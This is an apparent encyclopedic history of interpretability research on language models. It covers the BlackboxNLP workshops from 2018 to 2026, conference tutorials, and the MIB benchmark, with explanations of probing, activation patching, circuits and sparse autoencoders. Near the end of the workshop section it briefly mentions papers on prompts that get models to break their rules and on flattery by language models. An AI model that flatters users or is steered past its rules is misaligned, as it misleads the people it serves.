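# BlackboxNLP, interpretability tutorials and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: how shared venues shaped standards for studying language models

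## Two research communities and the methods they share

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its designers choose the architecture and the training data, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and nobody writes down how those numbers turn a sentence into a prediction. Interpretability research tries to work that out. Two groups of researchers have done much of this work on language models. They came to the subject separately, used overlapping methods under different names, and for some years published in different places. Since 2018 several projects have connected the two groups: the BlackboxNLP workshops, a series of tutorials and survey articles, and in 2025 the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a test for comparing methods. It is less clear how far these projects gave the field common standards.

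The older group came from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of both groups, trace this NLP analysis community to about 2016. Its members published mainly at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where the subject got its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018 and its own track at the main conference in 2020. Their questions arose because neural networks had replaced systems that used features defined by people, such as word classes and grammatical roles. In those earlier systems, one could in principle look up how much weight each feature received. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, describe much of the new work as an attempt to learn how networks capture the same concepts when people no longer specify them.

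Mechanistic interpretability (MI) began with image models. In March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* to study an image classifier neuron by neuron and infer algorithms from the weights between neurons. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic analyzed very small language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, and hoped it might explain current safety problems and help anticipate those of more powerful models. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 most MI research appeared on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, or at invitation-only meetings. Many newcomers came from outside NLP, and "mechanistic" took on several meanings, some technical and some social.

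Four researchers in Israel appear repeatedly in the history of the shared venues: Yonatan Belinkov and Dana Arad at the Technion, Mor Geva at Tel Aviv University, and Yuval Pinter at Ben-Gurion University.

### The methods, on one sentence

A reader completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to _" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually does too. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it holds a hidden vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the network has computed at that position so far. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vector for the second "John" at first encodes little more than the name and its position. Each layer adds to it, and after a few layers the vector may also encode that the name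 has occurred before.

An attention head moves information between tokens by reading from the hidden vector at one token and writing into the vector at another. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. At the blank, a head might put most of its attention on "Mary" and copy that name toward the output.

A probe tests whether a given property can be read from a model's hidden vectors. To build a probe for parts of speech, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, saves the vector for each word, and trains a small classifier to predict the word's part of speech from that vector alone. The model stays fixed throughout. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the model *f* produces a vector *f_l(x)* at layer *l* for an input *x*, and the probe *g* maps that vector to a property *z*. If the probe labels "gave" a verb and "store" a noun, and does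 as well on words outside its training data, the vectors contain information about parts of speech.

A counterfactual input is a changed version of the sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to _", where the right answer is "John". In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the changed sentence and stores its internal values, then runs it on the original sentence but replaces one value, such as the output of one attention head at one token, with the stored one. The rest of the network computes using the replaced value. If replacing a head's output shifts the answer toward "John", that head carried information the choice depended on.

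Researchers often measure the swing by the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a mean gap of 3.56 for unpatched GPT-2 small across 100,000 sentences of this kind. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

The choice of counterfactual affects which parts of a model patching identifies. Suppose the changed sentence replaces Mary with a random third name. Patching then identifies the parts that distinguish Mary from that name, which may not be the parts that distinguish Mary from John. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore fixed in advance which counterfactuals go with which sentence.

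A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a task. For the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues used patching to trace a circuit backward from the output, and ended with 26 of the model's 144 heads. In their account, the circuit finds the names, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Some heads, active at the second "John", signal that the name is a repeat. Others use this signal to steer later heads away from "John". The last group, the "name movers", attends to "Mary" and copies the name to the output.

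To check the circuit, the team switched off the attention heads outside it by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely it then reproduces the full model's behavior. The network's other main components, its MLP layers, kept running during this check. The model could not do the task when the team switched off every MLP layer except the first, so the circuit explains only part of the computation.

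Heads are fairly large units. The obvious smaller one is the neuron, a single number in one of the network's internal vectors, and it often makes a poor unit. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite a vector *x* as a sum of features:

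*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f_i(x)* *d_i*

Here *b* is a constant, each *d_i* is a direction in the vector's space, and *f_i(x)* is the strength of feature *i* on this input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once. The team used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a plain-language summary, mentions features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Training uses no labels. Someone names a feature afterward by looking at the texts that activate it, whereas someone building a probe has to choose the property first.

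### Information that is present and information that the model uses

A successful probe is evidence that information is present in a model, but it does not show that the model uses the information. Most of the later disputes about methods concern this difference. In a machine translation example from Belinkov and Glass, a classifier could identify the tense of a sentence from a translation model's vectors about 90 percent of the time, but the model's translations had the right tense only 79 percent of the time.

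Even showing that a network encodes a property is harder than it looks. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, describe an experiment in which probes for parts of speech did quite well on networks with random, untrained weights. Vectors in such a network still reflect which words are nearby, and the probe can learn the rest itself.

To show that a model uses a property, a researcher has to intervene by changing something inside the model and watching the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model from Google. They trained a simple probe to predict a property from BERT's internal vectors, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did much better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the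 stripped vectors. As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction, intact (%) | After deleting the property (%) | After deleting random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
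| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Probes could detect the start of a phrase from the vectors quite well, but deleting that information did not harm the model's predictions. Deleting fine-grained parts of speech, which the probe detected only slightly better, made the predictions much worse. Across the properties they tested (the table leaves out one, the end of a phrase), Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage. The damage needs to be compared with the random control. For grammatical relations, the procedure removed 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage, so we can learn little about grammar from that row.

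Interventions can mislead too. Elazar and colleagues suggest that a model may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them by the point where the experiment deleted them. In the Mary and John circuit, Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that copy the name only when the usual name movers are off. Someone who removed the name movers and saw a modest effect could easily conclude that they hardly matter. An intervention supports a narrower claim, about the effect of one replacement at one place on one set of inputs.

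Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. As Bricken and colleagues point out, they are trained only to reconstruct activations accurately from a few features, regardless of how those features affect the model's output. A feature with a neat label is therefore evidence that the information is present in the activations, but showing that the model uses it takes a further experiment.

The NLP community, like the mechanistic interpretability (MI) community, has studied both whether a model's hidden states contain certain information and whether the model uses it. The best paper at the first BlackboxNLP workshop already used a probe's mistakes to adjust a model's hidden states, which improved the model's handling of singular and plural verbs.

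### What would count as a shared standard

In 2019 Alishahi and colleagues, who had organized that first workshop, wrote that there was no consensus on how to evaluate the new analysis methods, and they asked for benchmarks and shared tasks. A year later Olah and colleagues wrote that researchers across interpretability did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results. They were less sure how to fix this. Some of their colleagues wanted a benchmark, but they leaned toward the approach of natural science, in which a claim about a small circuit is good if it makes predictions that could fail. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, still found "little unity in the field", though their survey first circulated in 2024, before MIB existed.

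Workshops, tutorials, shared tasks and leaderboards might each help unify the two communities in a different way. A workshop is a small meeting attached to a larger conference. Its organizers define the subject by writing the call for papers and choosing the reviewers. A tutorial teaches newcomers in a few hours, and its reading list largely determines which earlier work they will know. In a shared task, teams run their own methods on the same data and the organizers score every entry the same way. A leaderboard is a public ranking that stays open to new entries. MIB's two leaderboards use a private test set. For the Mary and John task, this set contains names and objects that are not in the public data, so a method cannot do well merely by fitting familiar sentences.

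A shared standard in this field would consist of common definitions, baselines, data, metrics and citation habits. The lack of each has clear consequences. Olah and colleagues build circuits from features and Wang and colleagues build them from attention heads, so "a circuit" can refer to different kinds of object in different papers. Belinkov asks how to interpret a probe's score of 87.8. The answer depends on whether the score is compared with that of guessing the most common label, a probe on an untrained network, or a probe trained on randomly assigned labels. Faithfulness has had two meanings, one that credits only the parts that help with a task and one that counts any part with an effect, and Mueller and colleagues gave each its own score.

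Data and scoring rules affect results even when everyone agrees on the task. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. In MIB, the same model gets 92 percent when it has to produce the answer freely. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the task partly because success is "easy to score", reports 79.7 percent. All three figures could be correct, but they can't be used to compare three methods because the sentences differ and so does the test of success, at least between the first two.

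Citation habits are harder to quantify. The standard here would be that people who use a method credit earlier work on it and test against that work, whichever community produced it.

A benchmark can offer the first four of these ready-made. Mueller and colleagues call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important", and that claim becomes a shared standard only when people other than the benchmark's makers act on it. Half a year after MIB appeared, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) still described systematic comparison of new methods as challenging.

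Several kinds of evidence bear on whether researchers adopted the standards. Workshop calls and programs record whom the organizers invited and what they accepted, and tutorials and surveys show what newcomers learned. Participants have also described the divide between the two communities. The benchmark's comparisons and the open competition help show whether a single scale can rank the methods, while theoretical work and replications help show how meaningful a high rank is. Citations and later use come closest to showing whether anyone outside the founding group adopted the standards.

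## The BlackboxNLP workshops from 2018 to 2026: organizers, calls and papers

Each year the BlackboxNLP organizers issue a call for papers, and afterward they publish proceedings with an introduction, a list of reviewers and a program. These records show who ran the workshop, but they are weak evidence of its influence. When a new topic appears in a call, the organizers may have been trying to direct research or responding to existing work, and the call alone doesn't show which.

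### Brussels, 2018

Tal Linzen of Johns Hopkins University organized the first workshop with Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi, both of Tilburg University. It took place in Brussels on November 1, 2018, as part of EMNLP, a large annual NLP conference. In their introduction to the proceedings, *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2018), the organizers wrote that neural networks had made language systems more accurate but harder to understand. They wanted to bring together people who were trying to study how these networks work internally, and to borrow ideas from machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience. They received 76 submissions, more than they had expected, and the program had three keynotes, eight talks and 47 posters. Alishahi and colleagues later reported 75 submissions and said that more than 600 people at EMNLP had signed up, a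 lot for a first workshop, though some probably didn't attend.

The report sorts the dominant work into four kinds. Some researchers changed a network's input and measured the effect on its performance. One team removed punctuation from sentences and found that this reduced the performance of neural parsers, which work out grammatical structure, more than that of the previous generation of parsers. Other researchers used probes. In 2018, well before the NLP analysis community had to agree on terms with other groups, it had at least four names for this technique: "auxiliary task", "diagnostic classifier", "probing" and "decoding".

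A third group built networks designed to be easier to understand. Martin Tutek and Jan Šnajder, for instance, designed an attention mechanism that works through a sentence in steps, which helps when a negation or a "but" reverses the sentiment of what came before. The last group used simplified or formal languages, such as strings of brackets that a network has to close correctly. Researchers know every rule of such a language, so they can more easily tell what the network has and has not learned.

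Much of this work concerned recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Only two of the submissions in the report looked inside the Transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models, and Alishahi and colleagues remarked that not much was known about why it performed so well. Some of the findings still resemble later work on features, though this doesn't show that the later researchers knew the earlier work. Alon Jacovi, Oren Sar Shalom and Yoav Goldberg found that in convolutional networks that classify texts, a single filter, a unit that responds to short sequences of words, often detects several different classes of phrase. Bricken and colleagues encountered the same difficulty with neurons five years later. Another team at the Brussels workshop made sentence vectors sparse so that people could interpret them more easily, which is also the purpose of the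 sparse autoencoder.

The program also included an early version of GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark with a diagnostic set of hand-annotated examples. Alishahi and colleagues regarded carefully built test cases like these as a first step toward standard evaluation of analysis methods, although GLUE itself scores models rather than the methods used to analyze them. The organizers made one early attempt at a joint exercise, which they called a "shared interpretation mission". Alishahi, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Proceedings of the Third BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks*, report a single paper from it in the proceedings, Jaap Jumelet's description of a software library for analyzing activations. The next such exercise in these records is the 2025 competition built on MIB.

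### The size of the workshop

The ACL Anthology, the association's archive of papers, lists the 2018 volume under EMNLP and later volumes under *BlackboxNLP*. Its totals appear to count the front matter as one item, so the table below excludes it. Extended abstracts are two-page summaries, often of unfinished work or of work from another venue. The 2018 volume included them, but from 2019 on BlackboxNLP posted them on its website instead. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

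| Year | Host conference | Editors | Papers in proceedings | Extended abstracts | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | EMNLP, Brussels | Linzen, Chrupała, Alishahi | 33 | 23 | 76 |
| 2019 | ACL, Florence | Linzen, Chrupała, Belinkov, Hupkes | 28 | 16 | – |
| 2020 | EMNLP, online | Alishahi, Belinkov, Chrupała, Hupkes, Pinter, Sajjad | 32 | 9 | – |
| 2021 | EMNLP, hybrid | Bastings, Belinkov, Dupoux, Giulianelli, Hupkes, Pinter, Sajjad | 43 | 8 | – |
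| 2022 | EMNLP, Abu Dhabi | Bastings, Belinkov, Elazar, Hupkes, Saphra, Wiegreffe | 37 | 13 | 76 |
| 2023 | EMNLP, Singapore | Belinkov, Hao, Jumelet, Kim, McCarthy, Mohebbi | 29 | 17 | 66 |
| 2024 | EMNLP, Miami | Belinkov, Kim, Jumelet, Mohebbi, Mueller, Chen | 35 | – | – |
| 2025 | EMNLP, Suzhou | Arad, Belinkov, Chen, Kim, Mueller, Mohebbi, Sarti | 32 | 26 | 99 |
| 2026 | EMNLP, Budapest | Belinkov, Mueller, Chen, Mohebbi, Sarti, Arad, Tutek, Feldhus (organizers) | – | – | – |

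The proceedings held about as many full papers in 2025 (32) as in 2018 (33). The number peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT made language models widely known. Submissions, however, rose to 99 in 2025. For *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) accepted 28 full papers, 26 extended abstracts and three papers from the competition; the volume's 32nd paper is the organizers' account of that competition. They therefore accepted 57 of 99 submissions, compared with nearly three quarters in 2018. The workshop has become somewhat harder to get into, but at these acceptance rates the program still mostly reflects what people chose to submit.

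The proceedings also understate how much work was presented at the workshop. EMNLP publishes some papers in companion volumes called Findings, and the workshop offers their authors poster space. In 2021 there were 11 such posters from Findings of ACL and EMNLP together. A year later, Bastings, Belinkov and colleagues (2022), in *BlackboxNLP Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, counted 28, nearly as many as the 33 posters for the workshop's own full papers. (Four more full papers were talks, which gives the 37 in the table.) Authors also have a reason to keep their best work out of the proceedings, because a full paper there generally can't appear in another venue, whereas an extended abstract can. The number of full papers is therefore a poor measure of how much research was presented at the workshop, though it is a fair measure of how much the workshop published.

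### Who organized it, and from where

Twenty-four people have organized at least one edition. Four of them worked or studied for a doctorate at an Israeli university at the time, and Yonatan Belinkov is the only one of those four who has organized more than three editions.

No one at an Israeli university organized the 2018 workshop, but Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University gave the first keynote, on recurrent networks, and was an author on two of the papers. Belinkov was a reviewer, and the volume lists him at MIT. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both organized the 2022 workshop with Belinkov, call him a founder of BlackboxNLP, but he is not among the three organizers listed in the 2018 volume. His biography on the 2022 BlackboxNLP website also counts his editions from 2019. Perhaps they used "founder" loosely, which is partly justified because Belinkov is the only person on the organizing team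 of every edition from 2019 to 2026. Linzen left after the second edition, and Chrupała and Alishahi left after the third.

For Belinkov's first edition as an organizer, *The BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Linzen, Chrupała and colleagues, 2019) lists his affiliation as Harvard University and MIT. The Technion first appears beside his name in the 2020 volume. Yuval Pinter joined the organizers that year from the Georgia Institute of Technology, and helped organize the 2021 edition from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. *Proceedings of the Fourth BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Bastings, Belinkov and colleagues, 2021) lists Yanai Elazar as a reviewer from Bar-Ilan University in Israel. By the 2022 edition, which Elazar helped organize, Elazar's affiliation was the Allen Institute for AI in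 the United States.

In 2022 and 2023, Belinkov was the only organizer at an Israeli university. Aaron Mueller, later the first author of the MIB paper, joined in 2024. The call that Mohebbi (2024) circulated for that edition lists Mueller at both Northeastern University and the Technion; by 2025 Mueller was at Boston University. Dana Arad, a doctoral student at the Technion, joined in 2025 and stayed for 2026. Two of the seven organizers in 2025 and two of the eight in 2026 were at the Technion, and the rest were at universities in the United States and Europe. Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University has not organized BlackboxNLP, but the 2022 and 2023 poster sessions included work by Geva and co-authors.

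This shows that Israeli researchers, particularly one Technion group, helped run the workshop for most of its history, but calling it an Israeli project would overstate their role. The organizers' names don't show who wrote the call in a given year or who chose the speakers.

### What the calls invited

In May 2018, Linzen (2018) sent the first call for papers, *29.2149, Calls*, to a mailing list for linguists. Its seven topics include scaling up techniques that researchers used in the 1990s to analyze much smaller networks, and applying insights from computer vision to language, which is roughly what mechanistic interpretability (MI) did a few years later. The table compares this call with three later ones: ACL's *BlackBoxNLP Workshop at EMNLP 2022*, BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for 2025, and its call for 2026.

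| Topic in the call | 2018 | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods from neuroscience or other disciplines | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reading properties from internal vectors (probing) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tests on simplified or formal languages | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Architectures that are easier to interpret | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Software tools | – | yes | yes | yes |
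| Checks on whether an analysis or explanation is valid | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Saliency, attribution and free-text explanations | – | yes | yes | – |
| Mechanistic interpretability | – | – | yes | yes |
| Scaling to large language models; memorization | – | – | yes | yes |
| Steering a model's output; reasoning; model failures | – | – | – | yes |

Most changes to the list of topics are additions, and four of the 2018 topics remain in 2026 in slightly different words. The 2019 call, LINGUIST List's *30.963, Calls*, already includes the question of how we know that an analysis is valid. That fits with Alishahi and colleagues' complaint the same year about the lack of agreed ways to evaluate methods. The only topic in the table to disappear is saliency and attribution methods, which explain a single prediction by marking the words that mattered most to it. They had their own line in 2025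 but not in 2026. Authors could still submit papers on them, since every call includes a note that its list is not exhaustive.

Mechanistic interpretability (MI) became a named topic in the workshop's call for papers in 2023. The 2022 call does not mention it, while the 2023 call, ACL's *BlackboxNLP 2023*, lists "reverse engineering approaches to understanding particular properties of neural models". The organizers kept that wording in 2025 and 2026. Saphra and Wiegreffe give a date close to 2023 for the end of the period when most MI research appeared on blogs and forums, so the organizers may well have been following the field when they added the topic.

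In December 2022, almost nine months before the deadline of the first call to name MI, the organizers gave a keynote to one of MI's best-known results. Catherine Olsson, a research engineer at Anthropic and one of the three keynote speakers, spoke about induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Mary Jones" occurs early in a text and "Mary" turns up again, an induction head makes "Jones" more likely as the next word. Olsson hypothesized that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from the text in front of it. In the abstract, Olsson called the evidence preliminary and indirect, causal for small models made only of attention layers but only correlational for larger ones. David Bau of Northeastern University gave another keynote, about finding where a model stores a fact and changing the weights directly.

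Researchers from the MI side also began to publish at the workshop. In the 2023 volume, *BlackboxNLP Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Belinkov, Hao and colleagues, 2023), Neel Nanda, a lead author of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, is the first author of a paper that the organizers chose for a talk. The second keynote that year had "mechanistic interpretability" in its title, and the day ended with a panel discussion. Adly Templeton also moved in the other direction, from the workshop to MI. In 2021 Templeton published a workshop paper on rewriting word vectors as combinations of a few interpretable parts, and two years later co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, which did something similar with the neurons of a language model.

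The contents of the proceedings took longer to change. "Probe" or "probing" appears in 8 of 37 titles in the 2022 volume, 4 of 29 in 2023 and none of 32 in 2025. MI terms became more common over the same period. No title from 2022 or 2023 contains "circuit", "sparse autoencoder" or a word such as "mechanism" or "mechanistic", but nine titles from 2025 do. Four of those nine come from the MIB competition, so the organizers themselves brought about nearly half of the increase.

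Titles are a crude measure, because "probing" sometimes just means asking a model questions, and many people who train probes don't put the word in a title. Three of the extended abstracts in 2025 still used the word in theirs. The count does suggest that at least a year passed between the 2023 call and a clear change in what the organizers printed.

The list of parent disciplines has barely changed. In 2018 the organizers hoped to draw on machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience, and the 2026 call lists the same four. AI safety motivated many MI researchers, but none of the calls in the table mention it. BlackboxNLP invited MI as a set of methods for studying language models, though it also accepted papers on safety. The 2025 proceedings include one on how prompts get models to break their rules, and the posters included three on flattery by language models.

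The main new feature of the 2026 workshop is a special track for papers that try to reproduce established interpretability results, with controls and effect sizes. The organizers had been asking about validity since 2019, and they noted that such papers are typically hard to publish.

### The main conference and the machine learning workshops

NLP researchers could also present this kind of work at the main conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that ACL opened a track called "Interpretability and Analysis" in 2020, and that two years later EMNLP had a submission area for "Interpretability, Interactivity and Analysis of Models for NLP". A track gives a subject a regular place in the main program, which usually counts for more in a researcher's career than a workshop does. These additions were a sign that the subject had become an ordinary part of NLP. They may also be one reason why the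 BlackboxNLP proceedings stayed the same size while interest in language models grew rapidly, though the records are not enough to confirm this. The 28 Findings posters in 2022 do show that much of the relevant work was by then coming in through the main conference.

MI researchers set up workshops of their own at the big machine learning conferences. Geva helped organize the one at ICML in 2024. Another was held at NeurIPS the next year. In *Call for Papers Open! Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025*, Neel Nanda (2025) invited short papers of up to four pages and long ones of up to nine. The scope was any work that helps people understand neural networks by using the networks' internal states.

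Under the NeurIPS call, researchers could submit papers about image classifiers or protein models, which have no obvious place at an NLP workshop like BlackboxNLP. But a study that feeds a language model carefully chosen sentences and looks only at the answers would have a hard time qualifying, though such studies have been common at BlackboxNLP since the 2018 workshop in Brussels. The two workshops still overlap a lot, and in 2025 someone with a new method for finding circuits in a language model could have submitted it to either.

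All nine editions of BlackboxNLP have been at ACL or EMNLP. Separate MI workshops started at ICML and NeurIPS even after BlackboxNLP had made MI one of its topics, but the people involved overlapped. Nanda, who signed the NeurIPS call on behalf of its organizers, had spoken at BlackboxNLP in Singapore two years earlier.

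## Tutorials and survey articles: what newcomers were taught

A conference tutorial lasts about three hours, so its presenters have to decide what a newcomer needs to learn first. Their outlines, slides and reading lists are good evidence of what they considered standard at the time. These materials reveal little about what the audience did afterward, such as whether anyone who saw a slide about control experiments went on to run one.

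### The ACL 2020 tutorial

The first interpretability tutorial at any of the ACL's conferences took place on July 5, 2020. In *Tutorial Proposal*, its presenters, Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick (2020), complained that the field lacked "a common framework and methodology", although it already had two BlackboxNLP workshops and a new track at the main conferences. Newcomers had to learn both recent neural NLP and analysis methods that nobody had standardized.

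The presenters responded by sorting the methods into families and teaching the limits of each. Their slides, *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP* (2020), have three main parts. Belinkov taught structural analysis, which mostly meant probes; Ellie Pavlick of Brown University taught behavioral tests; and Sebastian Gehrmann of Google taught visualization. A short last part listed other topics, such as adversarial examples and formal languages.

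The slides also include a questionnaire for planning a study. It asks for the goal, the way the researcher will quantify the outcome, the intended user, and how much that user knows about the model and the subject. The presenters filled it in for four examples:

| Example | Measure of success | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Comparisons of performance | Enough to understand the model and the subject |
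| Challenge set (a targeted behavioral test) | Relative accuracy across sets | The phenomenon under test, nothing about the model |
| Interactive tool for finding groups of neurons | Hypotheses about the model's behavior | Enough to understand the labels on the data |
| Visualization of attention | A better understanding of attention | Very little |

Two researchers who fill in this form can tell whether they are attempting the same thing. The form won't make their results comparable, because each researcher still chooses the measure, and the last two examples have no numerical measure.

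Belinkov's main example was machine translation. Older translation systems relied on hand-built features for morphology, the changes in a word's form that mark tense, number or gender. To test whether a recurrent translation network learns morphology without these features, a researcher trains a probe with one hidden layer to predict each word's tag, such as "verb, past, singular, feminine", and compares the probe's accuracy across the network's layers. The probe was more accurate on lower layers. But networks with more layers translate better, so the upper layers must be doing something useful. In a second experiment, the probe received the states of two words and predicted the grammatical relation between them, such as subject or object. Accuracy was better on higher layers, both for these relations and for relations of meaning. The network apparently represents word forms in earlier layers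 and relations between words in later ones.

The tutorial had more slides on the limits of probing than on its results. One problem is choosing what to compare a probe's accuracy with. The slides suggest using both low reference points, such as a control task with random labels that a probe can only memorize, and a high one, such as the best system built for the task.

Another problem is how complex the probe should be. If *h* is the hidden vector, the information it carries about the property *z* is

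*I(h; z)* = *H(z)* − *H(z | h)*

where *H(z)* is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H(z | h)* is what remains once *h* is known. Training a probe amounts to minimizing the second term. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers should therefore always choose the most complex probe, since it comes closest to the true value. They also showed that, under mild assumptions, *I(h; z)* = *I(x; z)*, which means that the hidden vector contains exactly as much information about the property as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would then find the same amount at every layer, and the differences in the translation example would disappear.

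According to the slides, this does not make probing obsolete, because researchers can still ask how easily a probe extracts the information. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov had proposed measuring this by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden vectors, plus the bits needed to transmit the probe. In one control task, a probe reached 96.3 percent accuracy on random labels, but the high bit count showed that it had memorized them.

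The last limit is that a probe measures only a correlation. As an alternative, the slides present experiments that intervene in the model. One was the best paper from the first BlackboxNLP workshop. In another, Anthony Bau and colleagues pushed single neurons in a translation network toward their average value for a given tense. This changed the translation from past to present 67 percent of the time, but similar attempts to change gender and number succeeded only 20 to 30 percent of the time. In a third, Jesse Vig and colleagues compared how likely a language model was to continue with "she" after "the nurse said that" and after "the man said that", then measured how much of the difference passed through particular neurons and attention heads. Newcomers therefore learned about causal intervention from the start, though as a remedy for the weaknesses of probes and not as a subject in its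 own right. The presenters closed by asking whether probing could become "less correlational, and more causal".

Pavlick's behavioral tests use a model's outputs, not its internals. A typical one checks whether a model prefers "is" to "are" in "The boy by the boats is smiling." Unlike a probe, such a test shows whether the model uses grammatical number correctly, but it reveals little about how. Pavlick also warns in the slides that researchers may overfit to a challenge set, which would be a risk with any later benchmark too. Gehrmann showed the audience how to build a small attention viewer. According to the slides, such tools help people form hypotheses quickly and reject bad ones, but researchers often can't accept a hypothesis without a full investigation.

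### How circuits entered the syllabus

In November 2020, Wallace, Gardner and Singh's EMNLP tutorial, *Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models*, taught participants to explain single predictions. If a classifier labels a film review negative, a saliency map marks the words that mattered most, an input perturbation shows whether the label changes when a word is removed, and an influence function identifies the training examples behind the label. Probing appears only in the introduction, as one of the other approaches. The tutorial's recommended reading list shares no papers with that of the ACL tutorial four months earlier, so even within NLP, a newcomer in 2020 could learn either of two rather different subjects. Wallace and colleagues listed evaluation among the open problems because there is no ground truth to check an explanation against.

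*Fine-grained Interpretation and Causation Analysis in Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2021) was a tutorial for NAACL, another ACL conference. The plan was to spend 90 minutes on neurons and 60 on "causation analysis". Readers today could misread the second term, which mostly covered attribution methods. These use gradients or altered inputs to estimate how much each word or neuron contributed to a prediction. The plan also included ablation, switching parts of a network off, as a way to check claims about neurons, but it did not include circuits.

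In March 2024, Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) presented the tutorial *Transformer-specific Interpretability* at EACL, the ACL's European conference. They described it as "the next chapter" after the tutorials of 2020 and 2021. They moved probing into an opening lecture on methods that work for any architecture and the limitations of those methods. Two of the six half-hour sessions covered mechanistic interpretability (MI), one as a lecture and one as practical work in notebooks. The MI lecture's references run from *Zoom In* and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* to the Mary and John circuit, but also include Vig's study of gender bias. Afra Alishahi, a founder of BlackboxNLP, was one of the five presenters, so at least some of the NLP community's established teachers were teaching the newer material.

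A NAACL tutorial later that year went further. In her part of it, Wiegreffe (2024), in *Explanation in the Era of LLMs*, covered sparse autoencoders, activation patching, circuits and causal abstraction. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes a small algorithm and tests whether changing one of its steps has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. The slides illustrate patching with a model that gives the correct name, Adriano Maleiane, a probability of 0.9. In a disrupted run the probability drops to 0.01, and when the researcher restores one part of the model's internal state it recovers to 0.2. The fraction of the effect repaired is

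(0.2 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.19 / 0.89

or about 21 percent. Each such measurement needs its own run of the model, so the slides also mention attribution patching, a faster approximation that uses gradients. For patching itself they cite Vig and colleagues, whose work the 2020 tutorial had presented as a way around the limits of probes.

| Tutorial | Main subject | Interventions inside the model | Circuits |
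|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2020 | Probes, behavioral tests, visualization | Examples, as an alternative to probes | – |
| EMNLP 2020 | Explanations of single predictions | – | – |
| NAACL 2021 | Neurons and attribution | Ablation, as a check | – |
| EACL 2024 | Methods designed for Transformers | Used to find circuits | Lecture and practical |
| NAACL 2024 (Wiegreffe's part) | The inside of Transformers | A main topic | Yes |

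A 2022 EMNLP tutorial on causal inference, which Wiegreffe links to, partly fills the table's gap between 2021 and 2024. These tutorials began covering circuits about a year after BlackboxNLP's organizers had put reverse engineering in their call for papers. The delay is unsurprising because a tutorial needs enough finished work to fill an afternoon, while a workshop can invite work that barely exists yet.

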